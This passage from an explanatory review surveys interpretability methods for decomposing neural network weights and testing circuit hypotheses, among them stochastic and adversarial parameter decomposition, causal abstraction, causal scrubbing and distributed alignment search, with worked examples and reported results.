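### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested whether the method finds the right pieces by applying it to small models whose mechanisms the researchers thought they knew. One type of model, which Chrisman and colleagues also used, compresses input features and then reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix handles one feature and should be a separate subcomponent, because the network does not need that column when the feature is absent.

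The researchers compared each true column with the closest learned piece. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and a length ratio of 1 means they have the same length.

| Model | APD, similarity | APD, length ratio | SPD, similarity | SPD, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

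APD already found the right directions but made the pieces too small. In the model with five features, SPD could use 20 subcomponents but used only five, leaving the other 15 with negligible weights.

The researchers then inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix between the compression and the reconstruction. SPD found two subcomponents for this matrix, because additional pieces would no longer have added up to the original weights. A method that rewards sparse activity might split the matrix into a separate piece for every feature. APD failed on this model.

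A harder model computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so most neurons take part in several computations. SPD split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. It split their output weights into 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, which the researchers interpret as a single mechanism of rank 50. APD had split the same output weights into about 100 pieces.

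*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes that difference to a poor choice of k in APD. But the researchers say they were initially unsure what the true mechanism in the output weights was. Agreement with a known answer therefore supports SPD's decomposition of the input weights, but the evidence for its decomposition of the output weights is how closely the resulting pieces reproduce the original computation.

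In the same model, the values of g depended on the coefficient of the minimality loss. When the coefficient was too small, one input activated several subcomponents of the input weights. When it was too large, the values for necessary subcomponents fell far below 1, reconstruction got worse, and the output weights split into roughly one subcomponent per input. A value below 1 can thus result from the training penalty rather than from how far the subcomponent can be ablated.

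SPD also succeeded when the researchers spread the neurons over two or three layers, although the results varied with the random starting point. Since each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, they still had to group the subcomponents that formed a mechanism across layers. They could do this because they knew what to look for, which would not be true in a larger model.

### A small transformer and two sentences in GPT-2

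*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers. They point out that a predictor of g that considers each token alone cannot tell apart two uses of the same word. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is probably more useful for predicting what follows "manager", but both can have the same activations at an early layer. So their predictor first gathers information from other tokens with a small attention network.

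They also added a reconstruction loss with every mask at its lowest allowed value, g. This would catch the problem with a and b above, because two values of 0.4 add up to only 0.8. It would miss the error of giving the separate weights from c to q and r a value of 0, because masking both together doesn't change the output. Random masks would catch that error, which is a reason to use both losses.

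The first test used a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. A special token appears twice in every sequence, and at the end the model has to repeat the token that followed the special token's first appearance. To do this, it needs the same two steps as the induction heads described earlier.

SPD recovered these two steps, using one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and one for the first value matrix. The second value matrix, which copies the answer, had 11 subcomponents, about five of them active at the token being copied. Christensen and Smith think it needs more than one because a single direction can't unambiguously encode which of 128 tokens is being copied.

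The output matched closely, with a reconstruction loss of about 0.0001. The KL divergence between the original and reconstructed attention patterns was only 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. The larger divergence in the first layer may come from positions that do not affect the answer, since training scored only the prediction at the final token. Still, it shows that a nearly perfect match at the output does not guarantee a match in earlier layers.

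Christensen and Smith then applied the method to GPT-2 small using two sentences, which link Kobe Bryant to basketball and Tiger Woods to golf. With so little data, most of the network is unused, and SPD could turn the spare weights into a new circuit that gives the right answers. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of layers with masked weights, so the pieces had to work with the original weights in the other layers.

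SPD found 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first MLP layer, two were specific to the tokens "obe" and "Bryant" and one to "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original weights greatly reduced the probability of the corresponding sport but had little effect on the other sentence. This selectivity suggests the effect is not just general damage to an important early layer.

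Christensen and Smith infer that some facts may originate in the first MLP layer. Alternatively, this layer may help recognise the name, and later layers may supply the sport. Suppressing the name would lower the probability of the sport in either case. They also report that the edited model still answers "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, which they take as evidence that the edit affects only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt doesn't contain the name, so a subcomponent that responds to "Woods" has no input to respond to, whether it stores the sport or helps recognise the name.

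The count of 96 also needs careful interpretation, because an attention head still operates when none of its query or key subcomponents is active. Its attention scores all become equal, so it averages over the tokens. For this reason, Christensen and Smith do not compare the size of their decomposition with results from pruning.

### What removing a rank-one piece does

The effect of editing weights in this way is the subject of Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. The work does not discuss SPD, but it studies the same kind of rank-one change. Suppose a component writes Wh to the residual stream and a researcher removes a direction u of length 1 from what W reads. The change in what the component writes is exactly

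Wh − W(I − uuᵀ)h = (Wu)(u · h)

The edit therefore removes one term with reading vector u and writing vector Wu. If SPD's subcomponents overlap, removing everything W reads along u can remove part of several subcomponents, while subtracting UVᵀ removes only one.

Khemais proves that, for a single component, this weight edit gives every later part of the network the same values as removing the same direction from the activations with the weights unchanged. The two methods therefore measure the same causal effect on a single input, but the weight edit stays in place for every input.

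The situation changes when someone edits several components and predicts the result by adding up their separate effects. In a transformer block, the MLP reads what the attention head has written, so removing part of the head's output also changes what the MLP writes. If r is the residual stream before the MLP, η the part removed from the head's output, and G the MLP together with the normalisation before it, the extra change is

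G(r − η) − G(r)

This interaction is zero if only the MLP's weights change. Otherwise, it is roughly proportional to η when η is small, with an error that shrinks with the square of η. SPD's reconstruction loss includes it because SPD runs the real network with the masked weights instead of adding up the effects of separate ablations.

Khemais tested the additive predictions on 39 ablations in five small transformers trained on a lookup task. The larger the interaction, the less often the predictions matched the edited network's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 ablations, a single threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it failed on the full set, and Khemais withdrew that claim.

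The theory also predicts when an edit makes a network treat two kinds of input alike. Suppose a positive score selects one way of processing an input and a negative score another, and two inputs have scores of 5 and −3. Removing terms that contribute 4 to the first score and −4 to the second moves both scores to their midpoint, 1. The network then processes both inputs in the way that suits the first and gets the second wrong. Khemais proves that this happens exactly when the removed contributions are equal and opposite and nothing else distinguishes the two scores.

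Real edits rarely meet these conditions. In the lookup task, the network receives either a key or a scrambled key that it must first unscramble. In one model, editing one attention head made the network wrongly unscramble ordinary keys on 93 per cent of inputs. Editing both that head and the MLP in its layer instead made the network treat scrambled keys as ordinary ones on 97.7 per cent of inputs. The theory rules out such a reversal if both edits meet its conditions. A looser version of the conditions held in 10 per cent of the cases tested, although both inputs moved to the predicted side in 44.5 per cent.

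Khemais's other main result concerns the difference between patching and ablation. Let α be the number a rank-one term reads and β the effect on the score of one unit of what it writes. Then

change from patching = β · (α on the other input − α on this input)

change from ablation = −β · α on this input

Patching a term measures how much its contribution differs between two inputs, while ablating it measures its contribution on one input. Suppose the current score is −1 and several terms each have β = 1, with α = −0.5 on this input and 1 on the other. Patching any one of them adds 1.5 to the score and changes the decision, while ablating any one adds only 0.5 and does not. The two methods can therefore disagree about a term's importance even without self-repair.

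A term with the same α on every input can matter under ablation but never under patching. SPD's masks move subcomponents towards zero, so its importance values depend on the level of α rather than on how α differs between inputs. Like zero ablation, SPD can therefore give a high score to a subcomponent that writes the same vector on every input.

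## Adversarial ablation and the tests on a language model

SPD checks its importance values with random masks, which can let a wrong value through. In the five-component network at x = 1, a and b back each other up, so at least one of their weights is needed. Suppose a decomposition gives both weights an importance value of 0 anyway. Their masks can then take any value from 0 to 1, and the output falls whenever the two masks add up to less than 1. With independent uniform masks this happens in half of all draws, and the mean squared error is

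∫₀¹ s · (1 − s)² ds = 1/12

where s is the sum of the two masks, which has density s between 0 and 1. The worst masks, both 0, give an error of 1.

Training minimizes this error and the minimality loss together. For example, suppose the total loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the two importance values. With random masks, the total is lowest when both values are about 0.19, and the worst masks allowed by these values reduce the output by 0.62. If training uses the worst masks instead, the two values add up to 0.95 and the output can fall by at most 0.05.

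Switching off everything with an importance value of 0 would expose this mistake, but not the mistake of giving 0 to the two separate weights that carry c to q and r. The table gives the squared error in y.

| Weights wrongly given 0 | Both off | Random masks, average | Worst masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to a, x to b | 1 | 1/12 | 1 |
| c to q, c to r | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

The worst masks for c keep one weight and remove the other. If a single subcomponent carries c to both q and r, even the worst masks reveal nothing.

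### How VPD chooses its masks

AdVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) adds to SPD's training a search for masks that raise the reconstruction loss. Bushnaq and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, published it in 2026. SPD's mask formula is m = g + (1 − g) · r. VPD computes how the loss changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it to between 0 and 1. The search can alter the masks only of subcomponents with g below 1.

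Starting a new search at every training step would take too much computation, so VPD carries the values of r over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per training step. For evaluation, it starts a new search on each batch, updates r more times, and uses the same r for every text in the batch.

Sharing r across texts deliberately weakens the search. Suppose 100 unused pieces of a network each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Together they roughly cancel, but masks that remove all the negative ones raise the output by about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to count such pieces as important. The pieces that are negative differ between texts, so a single set of masks can't have this effect on all of them, but a real flaw in the decomposition should show up on many texts.

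The training loss becomes

total = 0.5 · R_worst + 0.5 · R_random + 0.0002 · (M + 0.5 · F) + 10⁷ · E

R_worst and R_random are the reconstruction losses with the two kinds of mask, and M and E are SPD's minimality and faithfulness losses. VPD treats any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as an extra piece with an importance value of 0, so the masks vary it too. VPD keeps the random masks in the loss to prevent training from stalling early on and from neglecting average performance.

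F is a new penalty on subcomponents that are needed often. A single rank-one matrix can hold two unrelated computations that different inputs use, and the minimality loss gives no reason to separate them. The new penalty is

F = (1 / number of tokens) · sum over subcomponents of s · log₂(1 + s)

where s is the sum of g^p for that subcomponent over all tokens in the batch. Leaving aside the division by the number of tokens, a subcomponent that is fully needed on 8 tokens adds 25.4, while two that are each needed on 4 tokens add 18.6, so splitting lowers the loss.

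The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so its final values would favour giving full importance to one of the backups, a or b, and none to the other.

VPD also predicts the importance values differently. Each SPD predictor receives only what its own subcomponent reads, while VPD uses one transformer that receives the activations entering every decomposed matrix. The layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model they studied. They expect larger models to need larger predictors, which adds to the compute needed to scale the method up.

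They also correct an earlier result, in which SPD split some output weights into too many pieces when the minimality penalty was high. Most of this splitting disappeared once they stopped the predictors from producing slightly negative masks.

### Why explanations of single inputs should add up

Suppose a set of subcomponents S₁ reproduces the model's output on input x₁, and another set S₂ does the same on x₂. Combining the two sets might not explain both inputs, because the subcomponents added from S₂ might change the output on x₁, which S₁ alone reproduced.

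Requiring the output to be preserved under every permitted combination of masks rules this out. The subcomponents outside S₁ have an importance value of 0 on x₁, so the masks can switch on exactly those that belong to S₂ and leave the others off. The output on x₁ must be preserved in this case, and by the same argument the output on x₂ must be preserved when S₁ is added. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs in this way into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of the whole model.

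The same requirement makes VPD less likely to learn a specialised subcomponent for every context. If many such subcomponents overlapped, masks that switched on several at once would make the layer's output too large. In one test, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual amount. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with little change in reconstruction or in how many were active at once.

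For the argument to hold, the output must survive the combinations of ablations that researchers will use, but not necessarily every possible combination. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest judging it by the ablations that someone is likely to perform when studying or editing the model.

### Results on a small language model

The test model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, and left out the embeddings. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, the trained decomposition used about 10,000, including some needed too rarely to be in the count of 6,500 to 7,000. On an average token, 205 subcomponents had an importance value above 0, or 2.1 per cent of those in use.

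The next table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks. Compute recovered is the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss as it has under the mask.

| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction loss | Compute recovered (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with a value above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |

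The last row best shows whether the selected subcomponents are enough. The loss rises by 0.23, to a level the original model had reached after about an eighth of its training. The selected subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

Robustness depends on how long the search for harmful masks runs.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
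| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, masks on supposedly unimportant subcomponents make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that their search method is fairly primitive. A better search might find equally damaging masks in fewer steps, so the number of steps is not a fixed measure of robustness.

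### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide network with few active units, trained to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP, while the units of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with each method's version and measured the rise in prediction loss. VPD raised the loss less than either type of transcoder for a given number of active units. The same was true for a given number of active parameters, a measure that accounts for differences in unit size.

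However, VPD trains on the model's output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the output, in two settings. With clean inputs, each transcoder receives the activations that the original model would produce. With passed-on errors, it receives activations that contain errors from earlier replacements. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

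| Method | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with passed-on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with passed-on errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer has the lowest loss, but it is much less sensitive to the setting. Transcoders trained with passed-on errors apparently learn to correct one another's errors as well as imitate the MLPs. VPD is stable partly because its training already mixes masked and original matrices in many combinations.

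Transcoders trained on activations learned more repeatable directions than VPD or transcoders trained on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method from several random starting points and matched every learned direction with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on activations and 0.44 for those trained on the output. For VPD, it was 0.52 for reading vectors, 0.48 for writing vectors, and 0.28 for complete rank-one matrices, which had scored 0.01 before training. Braun and colleagues similarly found that sparse autoencoders trained on the output alone learned less repeatable features.

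An importance value therefore applies to a subcomponent of one particular decomposition, and another run may divide the same weights differently. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, low repeatability would be less of a fault, but it would also be harder to say which parts of the weights are important.

### From "princess" to "her"

To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importance values for that prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", they looked at the prediction after "lost", where the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for harmful masks during this step too, which left 150 subcomponents.

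They then estimated how strongly each subcomponent affects each later one:

attribution = (∂a_later / ∂a_earlier) · a_earlier · g_earlier

Here a is the number that a subcomponent reads from its layer's input, and g is its importance value. The gradient does not pass through any other subcomponent, so the attribution estimates a direct effect. One of the two strongest paths carries information from "princess":

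1. In the first layer's MLP, two subcomponents respond at "princess". The second of them is also important on female names and on other text about women, though it responds in some unrelated contexts as well.
2. A subcomponent of the last attention layer's value matrix picks up this signal.
3. Attention moves the signal to the next token, "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are important on almost every token, so this looks like a general habit of attending to the previous token.
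4. A subcomponent of the attention layer's output matrix writes the signal at "lost" and raises the logit of "her". Removing this subcomponent from the original model changes the top prediction to "his".

The other path starts at "lost". First-layer subcomponents that respond to verbs feed two third-layer MLP subcomponents that promote pronouns.

The researchers also pruned the network without searching for harmful masks, and instead switched off everything outside the chosen set. This left only six subcomponents, which form almost the same two paths. The table gives the probability of "her" under different treatments of the remaining subcomponents.

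| Pruning | Subcomponents kept | Others off | Others random | Worst masks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With harmful masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| With the others off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and they also work on "The lady lost her crown". But they leave out whatever prevents other parts of the model from promoting different words. Pruning with random masks kept 14 subcomponents, and the result also fell below 0.0005 under the worst masks.

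The larger set isn't a complete account either. With everything else off, the model gives "her" a probability of 1.000, well above the original 0.586, because this pruning rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original distribution. The attributions are local gradients, so they can mislead where attention is saturated. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a graph of attributions shows how strongly parts affect one another but not what function connects them, and that nobody could run the graph without the original model.

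### Whether smaller subnetworks are unfaithful

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the problem with the six-part explanation probably affects any method that looks for important subnetworks without searching for harmful masks. They believe this includes much of the published work on such subnetworks. They consider it a warning sign that the small subnetworks often do much better on the task than the whole model.

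The search explains only part of the difference between 6 and 150 subcomponents. The pruning that kept 6 also used a minimality coefficient of 1, compared with 0.09 for the other, and a higher coefficient favors smaller sets. In a second case, where the model had to close an angle bracket, the coefficients were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, but the sets still contained 14 and 158 subcomponents. This suggests that the search itself makes a large difference.

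The bracket case can also be checked against the original model, which gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents at the last token before the bracket reduces this to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from the larger pruned set leaves the probability at about 1.000 if everything outside the set is off, but reduces it to 0.021 under harmful masks. In this case, only the test with harmful masks shows how much the original model depends on these subcomponents.

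Whether this makes other published subnetworks wrong depends on the claim made about them. Failure under some other set of masks does not refute the claim that a set of attention heads can perform a task when every other head takes its mean value, but it counts against the stronger claim that the remaining heads have no role in the original computation. The evidence so far comes from a few prompts in one small model, and the subnetworks tested consist of VPD's own subcomponents. Nobody has yet shown how often circuits made of heads or neurons would fail the same test.

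Some of VPD's findings also suggest that whole heads may be the wrong unit. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing others had little effect. The query and key subcomponents are both important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, so VPD can find a mechanism that is almost always in use. It would have more trouble separating several such mechanisms in the same layer, because it relies on different inputs needing different subcomponents.

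### Editing the weights by hand

To test practical use, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They chose one in the third layer's MLP that is important on the first character of emoticons but not on the same character elsewhere. They kept its reading vector and replaced its writing vector with one that raises the logit of "o".

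They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank change to the weights. To measure side effects, they computed the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately on text from the whole dataset. LoRA trained on 10 examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit on the tokens near emoticons, but a worse one on the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA had a better trade-off on both.

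The edit shows that the reading vector detects emoticons, but not what the subcomponent did with them, because the edit discards the original writing vector. This evidence is narrower than the claim in Goodfire's *Paper Summary* that the edit demonstrates that VPD identifies real computational machinery. A linear probe trained to detect emoticons might have supplied a direction that works just as well. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

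### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues look for mechanisms that span several matrices by grouping subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens (coactivation). Another option is to group subcomponents that change the output distribution in similar ways, using Fisher information to compare their effects.

*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an unreviewed report by William Mayner on Goodfire's website, compared ten ways of measuring similarity between subcomponents. Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity would do better than coactivation.

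The main test used 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, because both put the pair together or both keep it apart. The adjusted version is

adjusted index = (Rand index − value expected by chance) / (1 − value expected by chance)

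A perfect match scores 1 and random groupings average 0. For example, if the true groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the grouping {1, 3} and {2, 4} agrees with them on two of the six pairs and scores −0.5.

| Similarity measure | Known mechanisms | Planted benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | −0.002 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.314 |
| Fisher | −0.012 | 0.361 |

K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix of the weights and also takes account of each layer's inputs. In the main test, each method received the correct number of groups, but coactivation also beat Fisher similarity in 99.6 per cent of comparisons over a range of other numbers of groups.

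Coactivation suits networks of this kind. If each mechanism handles one input feature, all its subcomponents are needed when that feature is present, so their importance values rise and fall together. Fisher similarity works less well when mechanisms respond to different inputs but have the same effect on the output. In the five-component network at x = 0.25, for example, a and e feed different readers but both raise y, so the direction of their effect cannot separate them.

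The planted benchmark contains 27 artificial decompositions with known groups. Coactivation carries almost no information about these groups, and it distinguished pairs from the same group no better than chance. Mayner therefore treats Fisher's better score as a sign that Fisher can help in some such cases, but not as a sign that it outperforms a method that works. In another set of constructed cases, Fisher's average advantage was 0.161, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.026 to 0.336.

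Mayner also wanted to test the methods on the 67-million-parameter model. The original plan required separate documents for choosing settings and for testing, but the dataset did not record which document each text came from. Mayner's new plan separated sequences of text instead. Since this model's true mechanisms are unknown, the new test compared groupings by how closely each reproduced the model's predictions when only some groups were active.

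Coactivation did best. Mayner summarised the damage as the area under a curve of KL divergence, and this area was 0.0109 larger for K-FAC than for coactivation and 0.0113 larger for Fisher. These differences are large, since the average area for the three main methods was only 0.008 on the sequences used to choose the number of groups. A control that ignored the direction of the output effects was 0.0070 worse than coactivation, so it did better than both K-FAC and Fisher.

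Two further tests used prompts that call for a closing bracket or a possessive pronoun. Removing the groups selected by coactivation lowered the log-probability of the right token by 7 to 8 more than removing those selected by K-FAC or by another gradient-based measure. Switching on only the groups selected by coactivation also restored more of the behaviour. But removing these groups did more damage to performance on unrelated text, so part of coactivation's advantage may come from selecting groups that matter for almost everything the model does.

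## Causal abstraction and the role a component plays

Researchers use causal abstraction to test claims about what a component contributes to the computation, which can't be determined from its importance or the group it belongs to. They write a simpler model of the computation, with named variables, and check whether the component behaves in the network as one of those variables does in the model. A component with a large effect on the output can still fail this test if its effect differs from the variable's.

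### Alignments and interchange accuracy

An alignment pairs each variable of the simpler model with one or more components of the network. Researchers test it with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. They run the simpler model on the base, but with one variable set to the value it takes on the source. They then do the same in the network with the aligned components and compare the two outputs.

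The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network works like a simpler model that adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. For the base input (1, 3, 5), the first sum is 4 and the output is 9. For the source input (4, 5, 6), the first sum is 9. Putting that 9 into the simpler model's base run gives 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also gives 14 when it runs on the base input with one hidden neuron set to its value from the source run, this is evidence that the neuron holds the first sum.

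One match proves little, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs:

interchange accuracy of C for V = share of pairs (x, x′) for which f( x | do(C = C(x′)) ) = H( x | do(V = V(x′)) )

Here x is the base, x′ the source, f the network, H the simpler model, V one of its variables and C the components aligned with V. If every variable has an alignment and the outputs agree under every such intervention, H is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. A network can produce correct answers for every ordinary input and still have an interchange accuracy below 100 per cent if it computes them differently from H.

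On the inputs 0 and 1, the five-component network computes the same function as a simpler model with P = x, S = x and y = P + S. The table shows the simpler model's outputs when P takes its value from the source, and the network's outputs when various components do.

| Base | Source | Simpler model, P patched | a patched | a and b patched | c patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
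| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy for P | | | 75% | 100% | 50% |

Component a fails on one pair, where b keeps p at 1. Only a and b together behave like P. The 75 per cent score for a looks less impressive given that c scores 50 per cent without ever changing the output. Any component passes when base and source are the same, because nothing should change. On the two pairs where the output should change, a is right once and c is never right.

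The simpler model omits component c but still passes, because no change in c affects y. The Stanford AI Lab would likewise conclude that a hidden state in the adding network plays no causal role if interventions on it never affect the network's behaviour. By that standard, neither c nor d plays a causal role. A researcher who cares about q and r can choose a larger model, with C = x, Q = C, R = C and y = P + Q − R + S. This model gives c a role and also predicts how changing q alone affects the output. Whether c has a role therefore depends on how much detail the researcher includes in the model.

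Whether a component matches a variable also depends on the inputs tested. With only 0 and 1, component e matches P on all four pairs too, because P and S have the same value and the output adds them in the same way. Including x = 0.25 distinguishes e from P. At that input p is 0.5, so P has to become the smaller of 2x and 1 for the simpler model to stay correct. With 1 as the base and 0.25 as the source, patching P gives 1.5, as does patching a and b together, but patching e gives 1.25.

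### Causal scrubbing

A single interchange tests one variable. The method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a whole hypothesis by replacing as many activations as the hypothesis allows. The hypothesis consists of a simpler computation graph and a correspondence between its nodes and some of the network's nodes. The test starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the data.
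2. For each value that feeds into the current node and has a place in the hypothesis, draw another input on which the matching variable equals its value on the reference. Take the activation from that input, after repeating the procedure for everything that feeds into it.
3. For all the values that feed into the node but have no place in the hypothesis, draw one random input and take their activations from it.
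4. Compute the node from these replaced values, and continue until the output is complete.

The third step is resample ablation of everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Redwood Research prefers this to replacing activations with zeros or averages because the hypothesis claims that these activations carry no relevant information, which can be true even if the network depends on their usual range of values. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss over many resampled runs should match the original network's.

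Whether the test detects c depends on whether q and r take their values from the same input in the third step. Suppose the hypothesis matches P with p and S with s and leaves out q and r. Because q and r both feed directly into y, they take their values from the same random input and still cancel, so the loss does not change. Suppose instead that the researcher writes the same network with two partial sums, u = p + q and w = s − r, so that y = u + w. The hypothesis still leaves out q and r, but they now feed into different nodes and take their values from separate draws. If 0 and 1 are equally common, q and r differ in half of all runs, and the output is off by 1 in those runs, so the test detects c. The test also detects c if the hypothesis includes only one of q and r.

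*Causal Scrubbing* encourages researchers to rewrite a network's graph into a convenient form before testing a hypothesis, for example by splitting a sum into its terms. In this case, the choice of form determines whether the hypothesis passes.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs with known answers. One graph adds four digits in a particular order, and each of 24 hypotheses proposes a different order. The method worked well on this graph, giving a squared error of about 0 for hypotheses equivalent to the true order and larger errors for those with more wrong intermediate sums. Shuffled labels gave an error of 68.2.

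Scoring a hypothesis by whether resampling changes the average error failed when the changes on different inputs cancelled. In one example, the correct answer is the sum of a list whose last number is always 1 or −1, but the graph's output is always 2 too high, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis that the last number is irrelevant is tested by resampling that number. Half the time the number stays the same. In a quarter of the runs the output falls by 2 and the error becomes 0, and in another quarter the output rises by 2 and the error becomes 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

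Checking the error on each input would expose this, and the post recommends doing so. This doesn't help with c, because its effects cancel on every input. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* raises the possibility that causes exactly oppose each other within each example, but suggests this is less likely in practice.

A hypothesis that passes may also be less informative than it looks. If it has one node for "sorts the list", it passes no matter which sorting algorithm the network uses. Causal scrubbing also checks only that an activation is interchangeable between inputs on which the corresponding variable in the hypothesis has the same value. It doesn't check what the activation's value means, so a component that stored 1 − x would pass as P just as easily as one that stored x.

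### Learning the subspace to patch

Testing every possible set of neurons is impractical, and a variable may correspond to a direction that doesn't match any of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction. Let h be a layer's activations and Δ the change in h from the base to the source. The intervention along a direction v of length 1 is

patched h = h(base) + (v · Δ) v

This replaces the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest at its base value. For a subspace with several dimensions, the intervention uses perpendicular directions and adds one such term for each. Training adjusts the directions until the patched network gives the output the simpler model predicts. The training loss is often cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the desired token.

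Published results often show a learned direction with a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how this can happen. If w is the gradient of the output measure with respect to h, then to first order

effect of patching along v = (w · v)(v · Δ)

effect of patching the whole state = w · Δ

The effects of any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others opposes it.

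For example, q and r both rise by 1 when x goes from 0 to 1, so Δ = (1, 1). The output adds q and subtracts r, so w = (1, −1). Patching both has no effect, but patching q alone raises the output by 1 and patching r alone lowers it by 1. No direction has a larger effect than q, so training that rewards large effects would select q. Patching q also matches S in the simpler model on all four pairs, because r and s stay at their base values and cancel. DAS would therefore report a perfect alignment for S at a place where no change of input ever affects the output.

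That verdict depends on what counts as the whole state. If the researcher treated q as a separate location, its whole-state effect would be 1 and there would be no excess to explain. In a transformer, the residual stream at one token and layer is a more natural unit, and *Whose Effect Is It?* uses that unit.

The experiments trained single DAS directions with cross-entropy on 78 tasks in six models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They covered 18,221 places, each a region of a sentence at one layer. T is the effect of replacing the entire input. At 16,489 of these places, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching, with a median excess of 0.14 T. In a movie review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86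 T.

Most of the excess comes from the training objective. When the loss targeted the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, instead of the largest possible effect, the learned directions had effects close to that target across all the places (a slope of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The same is true just before the output, where whole-state patching gives exactly T. In fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, directions trained with cross-entropy had median effects of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model, while those trained with a squared error aimed at T typically had effects within 3 per cent of it.

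The possible excess at that point depends on the angle θ between the mean change in the state and the direction that the output responds to. If that direction is the same for every pair,

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. At that angle, most of the change in the state has no direct effect on the answer, so a direction between the two can gain a lot by combining them.

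### A test for routes the network does not use

A learned direction can also have an effect where the whole state seems to have none. *Whose Effect Is It?* tests for this by comparing each learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state in its best context. To allow for backups, this reference is the larger of the effect of patching the place alone and the extra effect the place adds when the researcher also patches one other region of the same layer. The place is off-route if the learned effect is significantly above zero and above this reference, and the reference itself is not significantly above zero.

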